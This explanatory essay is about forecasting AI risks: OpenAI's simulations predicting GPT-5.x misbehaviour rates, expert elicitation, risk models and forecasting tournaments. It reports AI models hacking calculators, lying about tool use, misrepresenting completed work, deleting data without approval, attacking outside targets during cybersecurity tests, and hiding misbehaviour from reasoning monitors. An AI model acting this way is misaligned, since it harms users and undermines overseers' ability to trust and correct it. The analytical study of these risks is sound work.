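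Across the 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line. This is limited evidence of accuracy because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common and rare ones in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

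Predicting the direction of change is a better test. Among categories whose observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. The researchers also compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers only nine categories of harmful content. Of the 13 large changes in those categories, the simulation predicted 12 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

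These success rates apply to changes that turned out to be large, which nobody can identify before release. A developer needs to know how far to trust a large change that the simulation predicts. In the published figures for the nine content categories, the simulation predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right in ten. The predicted size was sometimes far off. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the observed rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

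### The comparison with no change

The main preregistered test compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Any forecasting method ought to beat this assumption, because it requires no new model and no simulation. To compare them, the researchers used a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecast gives a fault the probability p, and graders find K cases in N replies, its score is:

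−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers calculated that, if neither method were better, chance would produce an average at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66). By convention, researchers look for a p-value below 0.05 before they claim support for a hypothesis.

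The test can't settle whether the simulation is better or worse than assuming no change, because the result depends so much on two of the 20 categories. Leaving out false statements of fact would have given the simulation the better average, while its deficit would have been two and a half times as large without lying about tools. The score depends heavily on the most common faults, so underestimating false statements by a factor of 2.5 hurt the simulation's score more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

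The result also changed as the researchers revised their work:

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered in April, with outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, with outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The rise from 0.20 to 0.66 came from correcting a copying error. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They reported the mistake even though correcting it weakened the case for their own method. The simulation didn't clearly beat the assumption of no change in any version, including the only one they completed before release.

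The final p-value also makes the win over Challenging Prompts look stronger than it is. The researchers found and fixed a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation. The predictions from Challenging Prompts were also fragile, because the researchers made them by fitting a line for each category between the logarithms of the test rate and the deployment rate, using only the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the test prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a deployment rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

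The simulation is most useful when rates change substantially. It was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer who assumes no change will never foresee that a fault is about to become more common. The old model's rate is still a good prior, though, and a developer could adjust it according to the simulation, giving the simulation more weight in categories where it has been accurate before.

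### Where the errors came from

A prediction can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance in how the model's tools respond, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued people's real conversations with GPT-5.4. Because these conversations came from the new model's own deployment, any gap between the simulated and observed rates had to come mainly from the environment. The original simulation had used conversations with GPT-5.2, so the gap between the two simulations' rates showed the effect of the change in conversations.

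The two effects multiply:

predicted ÷ observed = (rate with old conversations ÷ rate with new conversations) × (rate with new conversations ÷ observed)

If the old conversations halve the estimate and the artificial environment doubles it, the prediction will be exactly right by luck. The researchers found that the two errors sometimes partly cancelled. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5.

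This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will do. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. But they came to this explanation after seeing the errors, so only new predictions can show whether the fix works.

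In many categories, the observed rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week for a single model than it did between that model and its successor. OpenAI may have caused some of this variation by changing the models' standing instructions during the same period. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 from one to three weeks after its release, and a prediction that matched those two weeks could be wrong a month later. They now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a longer period.

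### What the comparison can't show

The same grader judged the simulated and the real replies, so the predicted and observed rates could agree even if it missed many failures in both. The comparison tests only whether the simulation reproduces what OpenAI's graders would find after release. OpenAI had checked separately whether the graders were right. For the dishonesty categories, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning would appear more honest in both rates.

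The data cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, coding agents, conversations with attached files and "temporary" chats. They also left out everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who want help with something harmful may well prefer the excluded settings, so the measured rates could be lower than the rates for all users.

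Each simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show a user pushing back, rewording a request or slowly becoming dependent on the model. The researchers tried longer simulations in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they were only predicting how often single replies would break the rules. They also warn that their results come from a series of similar models and may not hold for a model with very different abilities or tools.

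OpenAI says the simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, and their search of the real conversations found none. They assumed that this search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. To support this, they cite a retrospective automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, which would have found calculator hacking before release. That was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

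### Later predictions and outside checks

OpenAI also estimated rates of harmful content for GPT-5.5 before its release. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the next series of models, the company could not fairly compare those estimates with the observed rates because it had since changed its simulation too much. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future.

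In the same report, OpenAI predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also predicts that Sol will misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI got these figures by comparing simulations of the two models, so that errors common to both would cancel. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. To check the environment, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but this excludes errors that arise when a new model attracts different conversations.

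Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and run programs, and a test agent with access to live systems could do real damage. OpenAI therefore uses another language model, with access to a copy of the original code, to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In simulations of work by OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that users would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI reports that it found increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored staff's real use of Sol. This supports the prediction, but the prediction wasn't based only on the old model's traffic, because some of the sampled conversations came from staff who were already using an earlier version of Sol.

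OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation with 54,218 coding tasks. Astra, Sol's successor, received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. If each flag had been equally likely to fall on either model, a split this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 times. There are two reasons for caution about what it means:

- Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic, although the gap between the models remained when OpenAI left out all tasks in which either model's reasoning did so.
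- The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be a fall in detection.

A model can also misbehave rarely in ordinary coding work but often elsewhere. In the same report, the UK's AI Security Institute describes simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

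Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's main study because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to share their chats. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to these conversations, and the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. The errors were much larger for the six faults most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, both of which are rare in WildChat.

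The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that AI companies mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and asks them to test each other's. Sheahan and Carroll did this on a small scale. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents test conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Both rankings come from tests, however. To check them against rates of misbehaviour after release, the other companies would have to count misbehaviour in their own traffic and publish the results.

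## How are probabilities built when there is nothing to count?

Nobody can measure the probability that AI ends civilisation by running repeated tests, so people who estimate it usually use the frequency of events that seem similar, or break the catastrophe into steps and judge the probability of each. Both methods depend heavily on judgement, much of which comes from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from specialists.

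### Borrowing a frequency

Suppose we treat extinction through AI like any other species extinction. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, so its chance of dying out in any century is about 1 in 10,000. We get a similar estimate from our own history. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If we treat each century as a trial and start with a uniform prior on the chance of extinction, the chance for the next century is 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%.

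Somebody who expects AI to resemble an industrial revolution has far fewer past cases to use. If we count the spread of farming and the original Industrial Revolution, humanity has survived two such transformations, so the same formula gives 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. This estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, since the formula gives 50% with no cases.

Technological accidents are common, but none has killed more than a tiny fraction of humanity, so we have to extrapolate from smaller accidents to estimate the chance of one that kills everyone. Suppose one accident a decade kills at least 1,000 people. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one that kills all eight billion of us should happen about once in 80 million years. If they are only about three times as rare, it should happen about once in 28,000 years. We can't tell from past accidents which pattern holds at that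 size.

The choice of reference class also determines what further evidence a person would need to reach a given probability. To reach 5%, a person who starts at 0.03% needs evidence that is about 160 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A person who starts at 25% needs evidence that is about six times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. None of these classes contains a species that built something more capable than itself.

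### Multiplying along a chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan towards goals and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
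| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

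The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the credences can produce a rise of that size. For example, raising the third and fifth from 40% to 60% each would make the product 11.6%.

Multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, provided that each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

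P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate well. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, we have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than we are, which makes the premise more likely. But the damage may also have frightened governments into action, which makes it less likely. Someone who judges the premise by today's conditions will miss both effects.

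Multiplying the average probabilities of several steps can understate a risk if the steps depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each has a probability of either 90% or 30%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. The two values are equally likely, so each step has an average probability of 60%. If the unknown facts are unrelated, multiplying the six averages correctly gives a 4.7% probability of catastrophe (0.6⁶). But if a single fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, determines all six probabilities, the probability of catastrophe is either 0.9⁶ or 0.3⁶, with an average of 26.6%.

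*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume the steps are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection. But estimating how the steps are related takes a lot of work, because five steps form ten pairs and ten steps form 45.

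An omission can make the estimate too high or too low. If Carlsmith's argument needs one more step, with a probability of 50%, the product falls to 2.6%. The estimate is too low if the chain leaves out a whole route to catastrophe, and his doesn't cover people who deliberately use AI to kill or subjugate everyone else. If that route had an independent probability of 5%, the chance of catastrophe by either route would be 9.9%. Analysts can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and few people check whether the ninth step already implies the tenth.

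### When most cases fall below the average

The six unrelated facts in the invented example give 64 equally likely combinations of high and low probabilities. The average probability of catastrophe across them is 4.7%, but the median is only 2.0%, and 42 of the 64 combinations fall below the average. This kind of skew also affects real estimates.

Multiplying uncertain factors often gives mostly low values and a few high ones that pull up the average, because a few low factors are enough to make the product small. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this effect in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) to argue that humanity could easily be alone in the galaxy even if the average estimate of the number of other civilisations is large. The same reasoning applied to AI implies that we probably live in a world where the risk is lower than the average estimate.

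That may be right, but it doesn't justify a lower credence. Imagine 6,400 civilisations spread evenly over the 64 combinations. About 299 of them, or 4.7%, would suffer the catastrophe, so a person who doesn't know which combination is real should have a credence of 4.7%. If she sold tickets for $2 each that pay $100 if the catastrophe happens, she would lose money on average.

Analysts sometimes take the geometric mean of the odds instead, multiplying all 64 odds together and taking the 64th root, which gives 2.0% here. This can be a reasonable way to combine different people's opinions, but it discounts the dangerous worlds too heavily when used to summarize one person's uncertainty about which world she is in. Seven of the 64 combinations account for more than half of the total risk. The difference between the average and the median is most useful as a guide to research, since evidence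 that ruled out those seven would cut her credence by almost half, from 4.7% to 2.4%.

### From a scenario to a risk model

Carlsmith supplied every number himself. A more elaborate approach builds a risk model, an explicit chain or network of steps from a hazard to a harm, and uses data and several specialists to fill it in. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe one for misuse of AI, based on methods from industries such as nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. Their basic equation for a cyberattack is:

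expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that without AI there are 50 criminal groups, each making 40 attempts a year, and that 5% of attempts succeed, each causing $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, 60 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected harm is $72 million a year. The total is 3.6 times as high, although no single figure has risen by more than 60%.

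The analysts start by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, has happened before or seems likely to change with AI. They then divide each attack into steps and estimate a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers make little or no use of AI. Past attacks supply many of the baseline figures, and a specialist reviews them. As a check on one reviewer, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities he received, and he objected to all three. (This shows that he was paying attention, though not that the other nine were right.)

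Next they link AI systems to the baseline using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that show how capable a system is. They rank the tasks by difficulty. For about five of them, they ask specialists to suppose that the task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that system is to complete this step of the attack. The answers give a curve from benchmark performance to risk. When a new AI system comes out, they should then be able to estimate its risk from its score without more interviews.

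In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each specialist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer again. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's reasoning.

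The researchers turn the answers into probability distributions. For the probability of a step they use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts they use a stretched version called PERT, whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If an attacker will make at least 20 attempts, most likely 30 and at most 100, the mean is 40, so an analyst who used only the best guess of 30 would be a quarter too low. If the number of attackers and the damage were skewed to the same degree, multiplying the best guesses for all three would give only 42% of the expected harm.

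The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces difficult algebra with many random draws. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get one possible total. It repeats this thousands of times, and the analysts use the resulting distribution of totals to estimate the average or the probability that yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars. All the values in one repetition come from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may also be pessimistic about the others. Mixing answers from different people would hide any such link, much as the analyst in the invented example missed the fact that settled all six steps.

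The simulation covers only the uncertainty that experts expressed about steps in the model. Murray and colleagues accept that attackers could succeed by routes the model doesn't list, but they leave these out. They also ignore the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. Their distributions describe uncertainty about average harm, not the spread of individual outcomes, so the distributions probably underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. The researchers recommend modelling such losses separately, but these losses are the main concern in debates about AI catastrophe.

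### Human and simulated experts on cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. These nine assessed a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates per person in each round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a specialist with a different background. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

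In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts can be compared directly, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if all three were 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times smaller. In the full model, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

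The human experts also disagreed more with one another, especially about quantities and about AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Close agreement among the simulated experts isn't evidence of accuracy, since all five were the same language model with different instructions. They also made mistakes that humans mostly avoided, such as sometimes predicting less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks as well as all the easier ones. The humans made errors too. One seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

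In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall was an artefact, because the baseline distributions had long tails of very high values and the simulated experts often replaced these distributions with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, even if nobody believes that the attacks have become less dangerous.

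Murray and colleagues say the exact numbers aren't forecasts and advise against using them for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because critics can point to the particular estimate they reject. In the ransomware comparison, which supports this, the human and simulated experts mostly agreed about whether attacks would succeed, so further research should concentrate on how many attacks AI would encourage and how much damage each would do.

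### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Building a risk model can take its experts up to a month of part-time work. Asking experts directly for the probability of a bad outcome is quicker. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries this way, in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the specialists could revise their answers after seeing the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

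The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over five years. For each kind in which they claimed expertise, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that those bodies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks.

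| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new precautions, and at least 5% for all 24 with pragmatic precautions.

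These numbers cover much more than doom, because the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000, so a purely financial disaster could qualify even if a comparable loss of life would fall far short. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot study, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

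The 24 probabilities can't be added up either. If each risk had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent, but only 5% if all 24 described the same disaster. Many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall probability, and they warn against inferring one.

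For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval around the average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This reflects how much the average might vary with a different group of similar specialists, but not the chance that such specialists are wrong in the same direction. They might be, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, and each participant rated only risks within their own field. Saeri and colleagues add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, a disagreement that researchers have studied directly in forecasting tournaments. Revising answers over three rounds can clear up participants' misunderstandings but can't show them what will happen.

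The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to exaggerate would affect all the risks. But the average severity scores of the top five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close to say which is the most serious.

### Testing the experts

Validation means checking an estimate, or the method behind it, against evidence that wasn't used to build it. We can't validate a probability of catastrophe directly without waiting for catastrophes, but we can test the people who supply the inputs.

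The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used way to do this. He gives experts a set of questions in their field to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will. For each unknown quantity, the expert states three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. For N questions, Cooke measures the departure from this pattern with:

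2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ are the four expected shares and sᵢ are the observed shares. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's results would differ from the expected shares by at least this much by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. Ideally, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers would fall in the four ranges. The first expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true answers fall outside the middle two ranges, which should contain 90% of them. His score is 0.00014. Cooke weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that giving very wide ranges doesn't earn a high weight. If both experts' ranges were similarly narrow, the first would have almost 6,000 times the weight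 of the second.

Murray and colleagues gave their experts calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally in the simulation. They could have scored the experts on questions about, for instance, last year's ransomware payments or the results of unpublished AI tests. But accurate answers would be much better evidence of skill at forecasting near-term cybercrime than at forecasting the collapse of civilisation.

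### Testing the models

Analysts can also test a risk model against the past, which is called backtesting. They enter only information available in, say, 2023, and compare the output with what happened in 2024. Jackson and colleagues see this as useful for cyberattacks but difficult in practice, because damage estimates vary widely between sources, which seldom record whether the attackers used AI. It will also become harder to find attacks in which AI played no part, which are needed as a baseline. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare the output with, so backtesting can only rule out models that imply several should have happened by now.

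Sensitivity analysis requires no outcomes. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how far the result moves. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the last premise from 95% to certainty lifts the product only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while raising the third from 40% to certainty lifts it to 12.8%. Whether AI systems will be hard to align is therefore worth far more effort to argue about than whether permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe. But the analysis can't show whether 40% is right, and it doesn't test steps the author left out.

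Researchers can also test one part of a model. In an uplift study, they randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task with the others'. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a computer, such a study can contradict that assumption within weeks. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for these studies in advance. One of their ransomware models also predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, by enough for security firms to notice. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would support it less clearly because defences, criminal markets and AI systems all change at the same time.

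No comparable experiment exists for the final steps of an argument, such as the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Experiments can therefore strengthen the early steps while leaving the most disputed ones untested.

Jackson, Murray and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures and comparing the results. Even if two models' estimates of yearly damage differ by a factor of ten, both might imply that better software updates would prevent more damage than staff training, and a government could act on that. Weather forecasters combine models similarly, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate. AI risk modellers don't yet have the records of past accuracy needed to set such weights. Agreement among their models is also weak evidence if the models all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts,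 or on language models that may share the same errors.

### Fifty years of reactor accidents

Nuclear power is a rare case in which an estimate made before there was much to count can be checked. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to combinations of causes, and event trees work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. The study combined failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves with judgements about human error, and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

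An outside panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that its stated margins of error were much too narrow. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate we would expect about one meltdown accident. The best-known list of such accidents has three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right for all reactors, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study examined American reactor designs and Chernobyl's was very different. American power reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000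 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one was about 22%.

The study's figure therefore looks too low, perhaps by a factor of three worldwide, but even half a century of operation is too short to confirm this. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at the 95% level, with any true rate between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300 reactor-years, a range that includes the study's figure.

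The study was also better at identifying causes of accidents than at estimating its margins of error. It listed small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Fukushima showed that multiplying the probabilities of separate failures can understate the risk when one event causes several of them. A single tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors, and three melted down. The worldwide record is five meltdowns if each reactor is counted separately, or one per 4,000 reactor-years.

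An error of a factor of three to five would be a very good result for an estimate of AI catastrophe, but reactor engineers had important advantages. They knew how their machines were built, had records of how often the parts failed, and could list most of the ways a core might melt. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where analysts can't list the failures in advance.

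## Can forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe be checked?

Forecasts of human extinction from AI can never be checked against a record like the one from half a century of reactor operation. The most anyone can do is score the forecasters on other questions whose answers can be known, then judge how far their skill on those questions carries over to extinction.

### Scoring a single forecast

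The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and the logarithmic score, which OpenAI used in averaged form to compare its simulation with the assumption of no change. For a forecast that gives an event the probability p:

Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, or p² if it doesn't

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

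Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The table compares this forecast with two lower ones.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
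| One in a million | 1.00 | 0.000000000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster's real credence is 10%, she expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090 when she reports it. Her expected score worsens to 0.0925 if she reports 5% and to 0.100 if she reports 20%. Statisticians call a rule "proper" when nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their credence.

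The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities very differently. If an event happens, the Brier score is almost the same for a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it one in a million, while the logarithmic score gives the second forecaster a penalty three times as large. If the event doesn't happen, both forecasters score almost perfectly under either rule, so two low forecasts of extinction would score almost the same if humanity survived.

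### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament for such forecasts ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts on policy questions, recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so it paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted the others' answers well.

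The median AI expert put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The median probability of extinction from any cause was 6% among specialists in all fields and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

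Months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. They report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be manageable until it becomes much more capable. Some participants attributed the lack of persuasion to the format, since the discussion took place in slow comment threads among mostly anonymous usernames.

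The expert sample was probably unusual too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median of the experts who stayed to the end of a months-long forecasting tournament, and other AI experts might well have given a different figure.

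The way the researchers asked the question also greatly affected the answers, at least among the public. In an accompanying survey, the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the researchers asked for a percentage. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to about one in 30 million. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

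### What had happened by 2025

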